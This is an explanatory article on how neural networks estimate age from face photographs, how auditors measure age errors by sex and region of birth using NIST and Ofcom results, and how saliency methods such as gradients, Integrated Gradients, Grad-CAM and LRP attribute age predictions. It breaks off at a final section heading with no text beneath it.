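# Saliency maps as explanations of face-based age predictions, and their use in demographic audits

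## How networks estimate age from faces, and what a demographic audit asks

Facial age estimation software predicts a person's age from a photograph of their face. Most current systems are neural networks, programs whose numerical settings are learned from photographs of people of known age. Their accuracy varies between demographic groups. Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, tested a network on 283,515 photographs from Aadhaar, India's national identity programme, and found an average error of 2.79 years for men and 3.10 for women. They repeat a suggestion from earlier work that cosmetics and styling may make women's ages harder to estimate. An auditor who finds such a gap may want to check that suggestion with a saliency map, an image that scores each part of the photograph for its importance to the prediction. The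 auditor hopes to see whether the network relies on different features in women's faces than in men's.

Saying that a network "looks" at part of a face is imprecise, because its calculation uses every part of the photograph. What a saliency map can show depends on how that calculation works.

### From photograph to age

An age regressor is a network that takes a face image and returns one number, the estimated age in years. SwinAge, a recent example by Athar and colleagues, starts from a digital photograph, a grid of pixels that each hold three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. A detector finds the face and locates five landmarks: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth. Software then rotates, shifts and rescales the image so that these points match fixed positions in a square of 112 by 112 pixels as closely as possible. The network's only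 input is this aligned crop, which holds about 37,600 numbers.

Alignment reduced the same network's average error from 3.77 years to 2.94. It also puts everyone's eyes at roughly the same pixels, which makes it possible to average saliency maps over many people. However, it somewhat distorts faces turned to the side, because the method assumes a nearly frontal view.

The crop then passes through many layers of arithmetic. In a convolutional layer, small filters slide across the image, and each responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs. Early filters typically respond to edges and later ones to combinations of edges, such as the creases beside an eye. A transformer layer mixes information between patches of the image, in proportions that depend on what the patches contain. SwinAge uses a transformer that mixes patches within small windows and shifts the windows from layer to layer,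 so information gradually spreads across the face. The last layers reduce this information to a single number.

Weights are the numbers that determine what each filter responds to and how much each intermediate result counts. SwinAge has about 36 million of them. In training, the computer compares the predicted age with the recorded one and calculates a gradient for each weight, which is the rate at which the error would grow or shrink if that weight changed a little. The computer then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. SwinAge's training repeats this process 80,000 times, using 512 photographs each time.

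Only a fifth of SwinAge's weights changed in this way. The rest came from a network pretrained for face recognition and stayed fixed. The age estimates therefore depend largely on features learned for telling people apart, and those features may well carry information about sex or ethnicity too.

Older systems were easier to inspect because their designers chose the features by hand: wrinkle density, skin texture and the geometry of the face (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025, *Facial Age Estimation*). Deep networks perform better, but their millions of weights don't correspond to named features. Saliency maps are an attempt to recover some of that interpretability. The simplest kind, the gradient map, uses backpropagation, as in training, but keeps the weights fixed. It records how fast the predicted age would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other methods cover up regions of the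 image, or divide the prediction into shares and assign them to pixels.

Guest and colleagues warn that saliency maps may not correspond to concepts people can describe. A bright patch under the eye might mark a wrinkle, a shadow or make-up, and readers cannot tell which from the map alone.

### Years, bins and thresholds

Some age networks are classifiers, which divide the age range into bins and score each one. Earlier work often left gaps between the bins (0–2, 4–6, 8–13), whereas *Facial Age Estimation using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) used bins without gaps. *DAA* (2023) notes that classification treats ages as independent values, while regression treats them as points on a continuous scale. Training therefore penalizes a plain classifier no more for placing a 30-year-old among the seventies than for placing them in the neighbouring bin, but it penalizes a regressor much more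 for the larger error.

Hybrid methods soften this, some by spreading each training label over neighbouring ages. DEX assigns a probability to each age and then averages the ages, weighted by those probabilities, so a face given a 50% probability of being 30 and a 50% probability of being 40 gets an estimate of 35.

A saliency map for a classifier usually explains the score of one age bin, while a map for a regressor explains a predicted number of years. Explaining a number of years makes sense only against a reference age. For example, the map might explain why the prediction was 61 rather than 40. The auditor has to choose the reference age, and a different choice may call for a different explanation.

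*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes age verification, which determines whether someone is above an age limit, from age estimation, which returns a number. Many uses need only verification, but verification tends to rely on estimation. In the report's first edition, NIST (2024) found that five of six developers had built their verification function by comparing the age estimator's result with the limit. It found no evidence that a dedicated classifier does better. Three of the six systems returned only whole years, which interferes with computing gradients because a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes a rounded number. The auditor therefore needs the value before rounding, which requires access to the inside of the system.

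Age checks now determine what many people can access online. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted over 69 million age checks of all kinds on 32 services in the UK between July and December 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. The most common methods were facial age estimation and matching faces to photo ID, according to *Online Safety*, a summary by the law firm RPC. To allow for error, services commonly set a "challenge age" of 25 for a legal limit of 18 and send anyone with a lower estimate to another check. The UK government also plans to bar under-16s from certain social media from spring 2027. Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026), published on 29 October, accepts facial age estimation as one of four suitable methods, alongside banking checks, digital ID and photo ID. Geist (2026), in *Ofcom Did the Work Canada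 Plans to Skip*, points out that all four require photo ID, either directly or as a fallback, because age estimation works poorly for younger users. Telecompaper's *Ofcom recommends photo ID needed for social media age checks* adds that 16- and 17-year-olds without valid ID will probably have to take action to get online. Errors in age estimates can therefore lead to further checks or refused access. If a network underestimates the ages of one group, its members have to produce documents more often; if it overestimates them, more of that group's children pass. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* described falling demographic disparities among the newest algorithms in NIST's May 2026 results.

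### Real, apparent and declared age

Real age is the time between a person's birth and the photograph. Apparent age is how old the person looks, which researchers usually measure by averaging several viewers' guesses. Researchers can train a network on either label. Because a photograph shows only appearance, even a network trained on real ages will tend to be wrong about people who look older or younger than they are.

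NIST applied six age-estimation algorithms to 1,991 self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. All six overestimated his age, typically by around five years, and very few photographs produced an underestimate. NIST could not say why. Something in Kalina's appearance may have caused the error, or the algorithms may have responded to information outside the face.

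The choice of label can hide a bias completely. Suppose viewers overestimate the ages of one group by three years. A network that learns these guesses perfectly will make the same mistake. Its signed error, predicted age minus true age, will be zero if the auditor treats the guesses as true ages, and plus three years if the auditor uses dates of birth.

Dates of birth can also be wrong, because someone has to report them. Athar and colleagues use the dates declared in Aadhaar records as labels, and these are the same records that SwinAge is supposed to help check. They acknowledge that their error figures therefore measure distance from the declared age.

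### What the auditor wants to know

A demographic audit examines whether a system performs differently for groups defined by race, gender or age, what in the image drives any difference, and whether that difference is unjustified. People often treat these as one question, although they call for different evidence.

An auditor can measure whether performance differs between groups using only predictions, ages and group labels. NIST tests software this way, without inspecting its contents. Hanaoka and colleagues report, without needing saliency maps, that accuracy depends strongly on the algorithm, sex, image quality, region of birth and age, and on interactions between them.

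Auditors use saliency maps to look for what in the image drives the difference in error between groups. NIST names many possible causes: lighting and focus; glasses, facial hair and cosmetics; sun-damaged skin, creases and jowls; and features such as skin tone, cheekbones and eyebrows, which often vary with sex and ethnicity. Some of these have little to do with the face itself. Border photographs from a webcam gave worse results than office portraits of the same people, so a group that appears more often in poor photographs could show a larger error for that reason alone.

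A saliency map can help narrow such a list, but it does not fully answer the auditor's question. It describes one prediction for one photograph, whereas the gap is a difference between averages over thousands of people. The map may also show what pushed the estimate to 61 without showing which part of that push was the mistake. Some causes are not in the photograph. NIST mentions the widely held view that networks do worse on groups that were scarce in their training data. That scarcity may explain the whole gap, but a map of the photograph cannot show it.

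Whether a difference is unjustified depends on how the system is used, the law and who is harmed by mistakes. *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* (2025) notes that faces age differently across ethnicities, genders and lifestyles. NIST argues that one should expect face-processing algorithms to be sensitive to skin tone and many other inherited features. A network may therefore need to rely on different facial regions for two groups to be accurate, and it may still be much less accurate for one group even if it relies on the same regions for both. Error figures also need a standard to be judged against. NIST sets no minimum accuracy because applications differ, but Ofcom makes fairness one of its four criteria for a highly effective age check, along with technical accuracy, robustness and reliability.

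### Where the group labels come from

Before an audit can compare groups, someone has to assign the people in the photographs to them. The most direct method is self-report, which records how people describe themselves within the categories a form offers. If a dataset lacks self-reports, annotators may judge race or gender from the photographs, which records the group each person appears to belong to. Researchers can also label the images with another model, which takes little labor, but that model's mistakes become errors in the group labels.

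Labelling mistakes can create the pattern an auditor is looking for. If a gender classifier labels many short-haired women as men, the people it labels as women will have longer hair than women in general, and a comparison of saliency maps may show hair as a difference between the sexes that the labelling has exaggerated. Random mistakes usually make real differences look smaller. If two equally large groups truly differ by 2 years in average error, and one label in ten is wrong in each, the measured gap shrinks to 1.6 years.

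Official records don't always provide accurate demographic labels. NIST discarded the race labels that came with its mugshots because it considered them unreliable. For another set of photographs, it used country of birth as a proxy for ethnicity, grouping 34 countries into six regions. It left out the United Kingdom, France and the United States, where immigration from other continents has made birthplace a poor guide to ethnicity. Country of birth also combines distinct ethnic groups, such as the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many smaller peoples in Nigeria.

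Sorting by skin tone would avoid some of this, but NIST rejected the Fitzpatrick scale, which AI researchers often use. Dermatologists designed the scale to grade how skin reacts to the sun, and lighting and camera settings distort any reading from a photograph. Even a perfect reading would capture only one of the many features a network may respond to.

Dividing people into more specific demographic groups leaves fewer people in each group. NIST's photographs of 17-year-olds included 1,563 of East Asian men and 316 of West African men, so the estimates for West African men are less certain. The Aadhaar test set of 192,096 people included 26 transgender people, too few for a useful comparison of errors, let alone of saliency maps.

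## Measuring age errors by race and gender

Once everyone in the photographs has a group label, the auditor can measure how far off the network's age estimates are in each group. The auditor has to do this before making any saliency maps, because the gap between groups has to be measured before a map can help explain it. The choice of error measure and the choice of photographs can each change which group appears to fare worse.

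### The size and direction of errors

Researchers usually summarise a group's signed errors in one of two ways. The mean signed error averages them as they are, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the minus signs first, so every miss counts:

MAE = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n

Here e₁ to eₙ are the signed errors for the n people in the group. An invented example with three groups of four 30-year-olds shows why an audit needs both measures.

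| Group | Predicted ages | Signed errors | Mean signed error | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32, 33, 33, 34 | +2, +3, +3, +4 | +3 | 3 |
| B | 26, 27, 27, 28 | −4, −3, −3, −2 | −3 | 3 |
| C | 26, 28, 32, 34 | −4, −2, +2, +4 | 0 | 3 |

An auditor who compared only MAEs would find no difference between the groups, although the network overestimates ages in group A and underestimates them in group B. Subtracting three years from every estimate in group A would cut its MAE to 0.5, but no constant shift would reduce group C's. This suggests that something raises the estimates for everyone in group A, while the network has trouble estimating age at all from the faces in group C.

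Real systems also err in different directions for different groups. In its first evaluation of age estimation, in 2014, NIST found that algorithms tended to underestimate the ages of adult women and of Asians, and to overestimate those of South Americans.

### Errors near a legal limit

If an age check has a limit of 18, mistaking a 50-year-old for 41 or 59 doesn't affect the result, but mistaking a 17-year-old for 26 lets a child through. Suppose a service with a challenge age of 25 tests two groups of ten 17-year-olds. In the first group, the network overestimates everyone's age by three years, and nobody passes. In the second, it gets seven ages exactly right and overestimates the other three by ten years, so those three people pass. Both groups have an MAE of 3 years and a mean signed error of +3 years, so the difference in how many children pass doesn't appear in either measure.

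Evaluators therefore also count wrong decisions. A false positive is someone under the legal limit whose estimate reaches the challenge age, and a false negative is someone over the limit whose estimate is below the challenge age. Hanaoka and colleagues report that algorithms from two companies, ROC and Neurotechnology, both had an MAE of 3.2 years for people aged 18 to 24 in photographs from immigration offices. But with a challenge age of 25, ROC's algorithm passed 1.2% of under-18s, while Neurotechnology's passed 7.5%. These averages gave more weight to older teenagers. ROC's algorithm also sent fewer adults to a further check.

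Raising the challenge age reduces false positives but means more adults need another check. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives an example from one vendor's algorithm. Raising the challenge age from 25 to 31 cut the false positive rate from 2.9% to 0.3%, but increased the share of adults who needed another check from 8.2% to 19.9%.

The same problem arises at other age limits. Athar and colleagues found that SwinAge had an overall MAE of 2.94 years but placed 21.4% of people with a recorded age of 60 or over in the under-60 group. They argue that audits should compare decisions, because wrongful rejections and extra checks affect people directly, whereas a 0.3-year gap between men and women does not by itself describe any harm.

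### A ranking that reversed

In a study that compared the same models on two sets of photographs, Puc, Štruc and Grm (2020), in *Analysis of Race and Gender Bias in Deep Age Estimation Models*, tested three publicly available models. Two shared a design called WideResNet but had different training data: one had learned from UTKFace, a collection of 23,708 varied face images, and the other from IMDB-WIKI. The third, based on the face recognition network FaceNet, had also learned age from IMDB-WIKI. The researchers tested all three on the 7,591 images of another dataset, APPA-REAL. On UTKFace they tested only the two models that had not trained on it. The average MAEs, in years, were:

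| Test dataset | Men | Women | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPA-REAL | 7.01 | 7.89 | 7.40 | 8.19 | 7.64 |
| UTKFace | 8.52 | 8.55 | 9.01 | 7.48 | 9.98 |

Black faces had the largest errors of the three groups on APPA-REAL, but on UTKFace their errors were smaller than those for White or Asian faces. The third model, which was tested on only one of the datasets, does not explain this difference, because the order of Black and White faces reversed for each of the two models tested on both. An auditor using only APPA-REAL would have investigated why these networks have larger errors on Black faces, while one using only UTKFace would have investigated White faces instead.

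Puc and colleagues concluded that image characteristics such as quality, pose and lighting probably matter more than race. Their two datasets also define groups differently. UTKFace has a separate label for Indian faces, while APPA-REAL does not, and the researchers suspect that it counts them as White. UTKFace's age labels came from the DEX network and human annotators then checked them, so some of the measured error may be disagreement with DEX.

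The near-tie between men and women on UTKFace is also misleading. Errors were larger for White women than for White men (9.63 years against 8.49), but much larger for Asian men than for Asian women (11.60 against 8.58), and these gaps largely cancelled out in the totals. The comparison also depends on the error measure. The WideResNet trained on IMDB-WIKI had a slightly lower MAE for men than for women on UTKFace, but a higher root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

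These models are old, and their errors are more than twice those of the best current systems, but the lesson about datasets still holds. Before trying to explain a gap, an auditor should check that it appears in a second set of photographs, preferably of the kind the system will be used on.

### Recent results by sex and region of birth

The gap in error between men and women has been more consistent than any ranking by race. According to Rijo, every algorithm in the first edition of NIST's current evaluation made larger errors for women than for men, in every dataset and age band. In the August 2025 update by Hanaoka and colleagues, 30 of 33 algorithms mistook girls aged 14 to 17 for people of 25 or over more often than they did boys of the same ages. One algorithm from the British company Yoti made this mistake with 5.6% of girls and 0.8% of boys.

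NIST warns that the numbers of boys and girls at each age differ in these photographs, which matters because 17-year-olds pass much more often than 14-year-olds. But the gap remains among 17-year-olds alone, where the same Yoti algorithm passed 12% of girls born in East Asia and 2% of boys.

For 17-year-old men, false positives were usually rarest among those born in Eastern Europe. The region with the most false positives varied between algorithms, and sometimes between versions of one company's product. Neurotechnology's first algorithm passed 84% of 17-year-old men born in West Africa, 76% of those born in East Africa and 36% of those born in East Asia. Its second passed 10%, 12% and 37% of the same groups. Both versions were tested on the same photographs, so the improvement for African men must have come from the software, and the first version's high error rates for them were avoidable.

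Innovatrics lowered its MAE for both East African men and East African women to below 3.5 years with one of the newer algorithms in NIST's May 2026 results, Biometric Update reported. The direction of the gender gap still depends on the kind of error. Onfido's algorithm, for example, had a false negative rate of 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men. Singal (2026) notes in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that the algorithms' rankings also change with the demographic group, the image resolution, the threshold and the weight given to each age.

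A shortage of women in many training sets could explain the gender gap. *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* tested a network on MORPH II, a collection of 55,134 police mugshots, 67% of which show Black men. The network's MAE was 2.47 years overall and about 24% lower for men than for women, which the paper attributes to the larger number of men in the training data. Errors were larger for women in every ethnic group except Asians, but the collection contains only 13 photographs of Asian women, too few for a reliable comparison.

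Puc and colleagues' results suggest that the scarcity of women in training data doesn't fully explain the gender gap in age errors. UTKFace has about 1.1 men per woman, while IMDB-WIKI has about 1.4. If this imbalance caused the gap, the WideResNet trained on UTKFace should have had the smaller gap. But on APPA-REAL, its gap was 1.27 years, compared with 1.12 for the version trained on IMDB-WIKI. The two training sets also differ in other ways, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

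### Regression to the mean

Age networks tend to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of old people, a pattern called regression to the mean. Athar and colleagues found it in their Aadhaar photographs and in every public dataset they analysed, with overestimates typically changing to underestimates between the ages of 30 and 40. On AgeDB, a collection of celebrity photographs, the mean signed error was −0.08 years overall, but +4.77 years for people under 20 and −3.74 years for those aged 60 or over. In the Aadhaar photographs, the errors for the same age groups were smaller, at +0.30 and −2.23 years.

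This happens partly because people of different ages can have similar-looking faces. When training penalises squared errors, the network's best prediction for a face is the average age of the people in the training data who look like that. Suppose people who look about 65 are anywhere from 55 to 75. If the training data contain many more 55-year-olds than 75-year-olds, that average will be below 65.

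Regression to the mean can make a network's mean signed error differ between demographic groups simply because the groups differ in age. For example, a network might estimate every age as a tenth of the way from the person's true age to 35, regardless of race or gender. A group with an average age of 25 would then get an average estimate of 26, one year too high, and a group with an average age of 55 would get an average estimate of 53, two years too low. The groups' mean signed errors would differ by three years.

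The size of errors also varies with age. On MORPH II, the MAE in *Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* rose from 1.62 years at ages 15 to 19 to 3.25 at 50 to 54. It reached 9.56 at 65 to 69, an age band with only 56 training photographs. A group with more older people will therefore tend to have a larger MAE. Auditors can reduce this problem by comparing people of similar ages, although narrow age bands may contain too few people for a reliable comparison. In one of Athar and colleagues' datasets, a single mislabelled image produced an apparent bias of −14.11 years for people aged 60 or over.

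Regression to the mean may also help reconcile two NIST findings. The 2014 algorithms tended to underestimate the ages of adult women, whereas most of the 2025 algorithms overestimated the ages of teenage girls more often than those of teenage boys. If female faces give a network less reliable evidence of age, its estimates for them will shift further towards the middle of the age range, making younger faces seem older and older faces seem younger. The algorithms are eleven years apart, so this is only a possibility, but an auditor could test it by plotting signed error against age for each sex.

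### Expression, make-up and image quality

Estimates of a person's age can vary considerably between images taken close together in time. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimators on successive frames of a one-minute video of a co-author. The estimates varied even while he sat almost still, and varied more when he talked, smiled and frowned. They also tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. For Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits, estimates on successive days differed by an average of about one to three years, depending on the algorithm. A gap of 0.3 years between groups is much smaller than this, so it can only be detected by averaging over many people.

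Smiling fairly consistently raises age estimates. Ganel, Sofer and Goodale (2022), in *Biases in human perception of facial age*, compared people's guesses with the estimates of a large sample of AI systems. Both were higher for smiling faces than for neutral ones, and the difference was larger for the AI systems. A plausible reason is that smiling creases the skin around the eyes, much as ageing does. If smiling adds two years to an estimate, and 70% of the women in a dataset smile but only 40% of the men, that alone will raise women's mean signed error by 0.6 years relative to men's. In the same study, the AI systems' accuracy also fell more sharply than people's for older faces and for women's faces.

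The evidence on make-up is less direct. Puc and colleagues suggest that make-up partly explains women's larger errors, but they did not measure it, and NIST's evaluation excludes the effects of cosmetics. In *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression*, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2019) built information about gender, ethnicity, make-up and expression into an age network, which improved its estimates of both apparent and real age on APPA-REAL. The result shows that these attributes together are informative about the errors, but it does not isolate the effect of make-up.

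Poor photographs increase some algorithms' errors much more than others'. In Hanaoka and colleagues' results for people aged 18 to 24, an algorithm from Jumio had an MAE of 3.4 years on office portraits and 5.6 on border webcam images, while one from Idemia had MAEs of 2.6 and 2.5. Jumio's algorithm also returned no estimate for 4.3% of the border images, and the MAE excludes such failures. If an algorithm fails more often on one group's photographs, its MAE for that group may understate how poorly it serves them. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reported in January 2026 that NIST's results now break down the MAE by image resolution, measured as the number of pixels between the pupils.

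An auditor can record expression, glasses, make-up and image quality, then compare groups using photographs that are similar in these respects. If the gap in error between groups shrinks after matching on a factor, that factor probably contributed to the gap, but only deliberately altering the factor in the image can test whether it changes the age estimate. Comparisons of saliency maps need the same matching, because these factors can alter the maps too. NIST's results show that errors are larger on worse photographs, but not which defect is responsible, because NIST has not yet analysed in detail how errors relate to measured sharpness, exposure and head orientation.

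## Computing a saliency map for an age prediction

After measuring a gap and matching the photographs, an auditor can compute a saliency map for each face. Some common methods give each pixel a share of the prediction in years, others give a rate of change, and others give a score with no unit.

A toy regressor makes the differences easier to follow. Instead of 37,600 numbers, it has two inputs, each between 0 and 1: a score e for wrinkles around the eyes and a score h for grey hair. Its formula is

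age = 20 + 40e + 10h

For a person with e = 0.9 and h = 0.5, it predicts 20 + 36 + 5 = 61 years.

### Gradients

With f for the network and xᵢ for one input, the rate of change that a plain gradient map records is

Gᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The toy regressor's gradients are 40 for wrinkles and 10 for hair, so raising the wrinkle score by 0.01 would add 0.4 years. For a real photograph, the gradients are in years per unit of brightness, so their values depend on the brightness scale. A gradient of 51 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

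Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed gradient maps for an image classifier, using one backward pass per map. Each pixel had three gradients, one per colour, and they kept the largest absolute value. They reasoned that, for images very close to the given one, a network behaves roughly like a linear formula whose coefficients are the gradients. The toy regressor is linear everywhere, but a real network may respond quite differently to a larger change in the image.

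A gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a feature, not how much the feature contributed to it. In the toy regressor, the gradient for hair is 10 whether a person's hair is completely grey or not grey at all. In real networks the gradients vary from face to face, but a large gradient still doesn't mean the feature added many years to a person's estimated age.

The sign of a pixel's gradient is also easy to misread. Wrinkles usually appear as dark lines, so if a network treats them as signs of age, brightening those pixels will tend to lower the estimate. Brightening dark hair towards grey will tend to raise it. The gradients have opposite signs, although wrinkles and grey hair both make a person look older. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) describe the same problem in *SmoothGrad* for dark and light balls on contrasting backgrounds, and found that absolute values gave clearer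 maps of everyday photographs. Taking absolute values is reasonable if the auditor only wants to know where the network is sensitive, but it discards whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the estimated age.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each gradient by the input itself turns a rate into a number of years:

xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

In the toy regressor, multiplying each gradient by its input gives 36 years for wrinkles (0.9 × 40) and 5 years for hair (0.5 × 10). Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, interpret this product as a linear estimate of how much the output would change if the input were set to zero.

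A pixel value of zero means black on a brightness scale that starts at 0. For many networks, the software first subtracts the average colour of the training images, and zero then means that average colour. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a pixel with a value of zero can never show up on a map that multiplies the gradients by the input, however much the network relies on that pixel. The multiplication also copies edges from the photograph into the map. The map may then look more like a face than the gradients do, without giving the auditor any more information about the network.

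Gradients fail in another way when a feature is saturated, meaning that more of it no longer changes the output. Suppose the toy regressor also has a score s for age spots, which add 12 years per unit until s reaches 0.5 and nothing after that:

age = 20 + 40e + 10h + 12 × min(s, 0.5)

If the same person has s = 0.8, age spots add 6 years and the prediction rises to 67. But a few more or fewer spots would not change the prediction, so their gradient is zero, and so is gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues saw a similar failure in a network trained to recognise DNA sequences containing two particular patterns. Gradient times input missed one of the patterns in a sequence that the network had classified correctly.

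Saturation could mislead an audit. If heavy wrinkling saturates a network's response, a group with many heavily wrinkled faces could have weak gradients around the eyes even though wrinkles raise that group's age estimates more than any other group's.

### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs often look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues suggest this is because gradients fluctuate sharply between nearly identical images. When they added invisible noise to an image, the gradients of a single pixel changed considerably, although the network still classified the image correctly.

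SmoothGrad averages out these fluctuations. The software adds random noise to every pixel, computes a gradient map, and repeats this with fresh noise n times:

SmoothGradᵢ = (1/n) × Σ ∂f(x + noise)/∂xᵢ

The map's values are still in years per unit of brightness. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the brightness range, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because nobody knows what the correct map of a real network looks like, so a smoother map, though easier to read, may not be more accurate.

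SmoothGrad does little to correct saturation. With a noise level of 0.15, only about 2% of the noisy copies in the toy example have an age-spot score below 0.5, where the gradient is 12. The average gradient is therefore about 0.3.

The noise can also produce impossible inputs. In the toy example, it pushes the wrinkle score above 1 in about a quarter of the copies. In a photograph, it can make pixels brighter than white or darker than black. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that such samples leave extra noise in almost every SmoothGrad map, in a proportion of up to 12.6%.

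### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method that handles saturation by looking at more than one point. The user chooses a baseline image x′, such as a black image. The software blends gradually from the baseline to the photograph, computes the gradients at each step, averages them, and multiplies each average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline:

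IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. In the toy example with a baseline of zero for every score, the gradients for wrinkles and hair never change, so their attributions are again 36 and 5 years. The age-spot score rises from 0 to 0.8 along the path. Its gradient is 12 for the first 62.5% of the path and zero afterwards, so it averages 7.5. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 6 years, which is exactly what the spots contribute.

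| Method | Wrinkles | Grey hair | Age spots | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40 | 10 | 0 | years per unit of score |
| SmoothGrad | 40 | 10 | 0.3 | years per unit of score |
| Gradient times input | 36 | 5 | 0 | years |
| Integrated Gradients | 36 | 5 | 6 | years |

The attributions from Integrated Gradients add up to 47 years, the difference between the model's prediction of 67 and its prediction of 20 for the baseline. This property, called completeness, holds for almost any network and baseline. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning.

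Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. The age spots get 5.76 years instead of 6 with ten steps, and 5.95 with a hundred. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is too far off. At 300 steps, an audit of 10,000 faces requires three million gradient calculations, compared with 10,000 for plain gradient maps.

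An object classifier typically gives a black image a score near zero, so the attributions can be read as shares of the whole score. An age regressor may return any age for a black image, perhaps 20 or 35, and the attributions then explain the difference between the predicted age and that arbitrary age. Black baselines are also a problem when groups differ in skin brightness.

Completeness fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first input. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives each input half, because it switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the resulting changes. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either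 answer seems somewhat subjective. Mathematicians have since found several sets of assumptions that single out Integrated Gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of them fixes the path in advance. An auditor should therefore be cautious about reading "wrinkles added 12 years" as a fact about the network, especially where features interact.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of a convolutional network instead of on the pixels. That layer has many channels, each a small grid that records where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, compute an average gradient for each channel, use these averages as weights to add up the channels, and replace negative results with zero:

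wₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ wₖAᵏ)

Aᵏ is the grid for channel k, Z is the number of cells in it, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, the grid has only 14 by 14 cells. Software enlarges it to cover the photograph, which produces smooth patches that can't separate the creases beside an eye from the eyelid.

Coarse maps can still be informative. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM highlighted people's faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%. The map only had to separate the face and hair from the rest of the picture. An aligned face crop is nearly all face, so a patch of the same size is much less informative.

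Any output with a gradient can replace the class score, including a predicted age. In *Age Estimation of the Cervical Vertebrae Region Using Deep Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied Grad-CAM this way to a network that estimates age from neck X-rays, and kept the step that removes negative values. They trained and tested the network on images of 20,174 patients aged 4 to 40.

Removing negative values is hard to justify for an age regressor. Selvaraju and colleagues remove them because, in a classifier, they probably belong to other categories, such as a dog in the picture when the map is for the cat. Age regression has no other categories, and a negative value marks something that makes the person look younger. If wrinkles add ten years to an estimate and smooth cheeks subtract eight, a standard Grad-CAM map shows only the wrinkles. Likewise, a map of a five-year-old's X-ray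 shows what raised the estimate but not what kept it low.

Leaving out the ReLU solves this problem. Another option is to reverse the signs of the gradients and compute a second map, which Selvaraju and colleagues suggest for finding regions that lower a class score. For age, this second map would highlight the regions that lower the estimate.

A finished Grad-CAM map usually has no meaningful unit. Before the ReLU, each cell holds a gradient multiplied by an activation. This product is technically in years, but in most networks the cells don't add up to any particular difference in age. Software then often rescales each map so that its highest value is 1. As a result, a face whose eyes raised the estimate by 20 years can have a map that looks the same as that of a face whose eyes raised it by 2.

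### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a backward method known as LRP that divides up the prediction itself. It starts with the full predicted age at the output. Each neuron, or unit of the network, then passes its share back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each contributed:

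Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σⱼ zⱼₖ) × Rₖ

Rₖ is the share that neuron k has received, and zⱼₖ is neuron j's contribution to neuron k. In the simplest version, zⱼₖ is the activation of j multiplied by the weight between the two neurons. The process continues down to the pixels in a single backward pass, and the resulting scores are in years.

Even the original two-input toy regressor has more than one LRP explanation. Its prediction of 61 years is the sum of 36 from wrinkles, 5 from hair and a constant of 20. If the LRP rule assigns 20 years to the constant, wrinkles get 36 and hair gets 5. If the rule ignores the constant, it divides all 61 years between the two features in proportion to their contributions, so wrinkles get 53.6 and hair gets 7.4.

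LRP is closely related to gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that its basic version gives the same result as gradient times input in piecewise linear networks, provided the bias terms keep their shares of the relevance. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved more general conditions under which four such methods agree exactly or approximately. Other versions of LRP use different rules in different layers, often to reduce noise.

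Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP depends on how a network is built. They constructed two small networks that return the same output for every input, yet LRP gives them different attributions. Gradients and Integrated Gradients depend only on the outputs, so they give both networks the same attributions.

### Why a regressor needs a reference age

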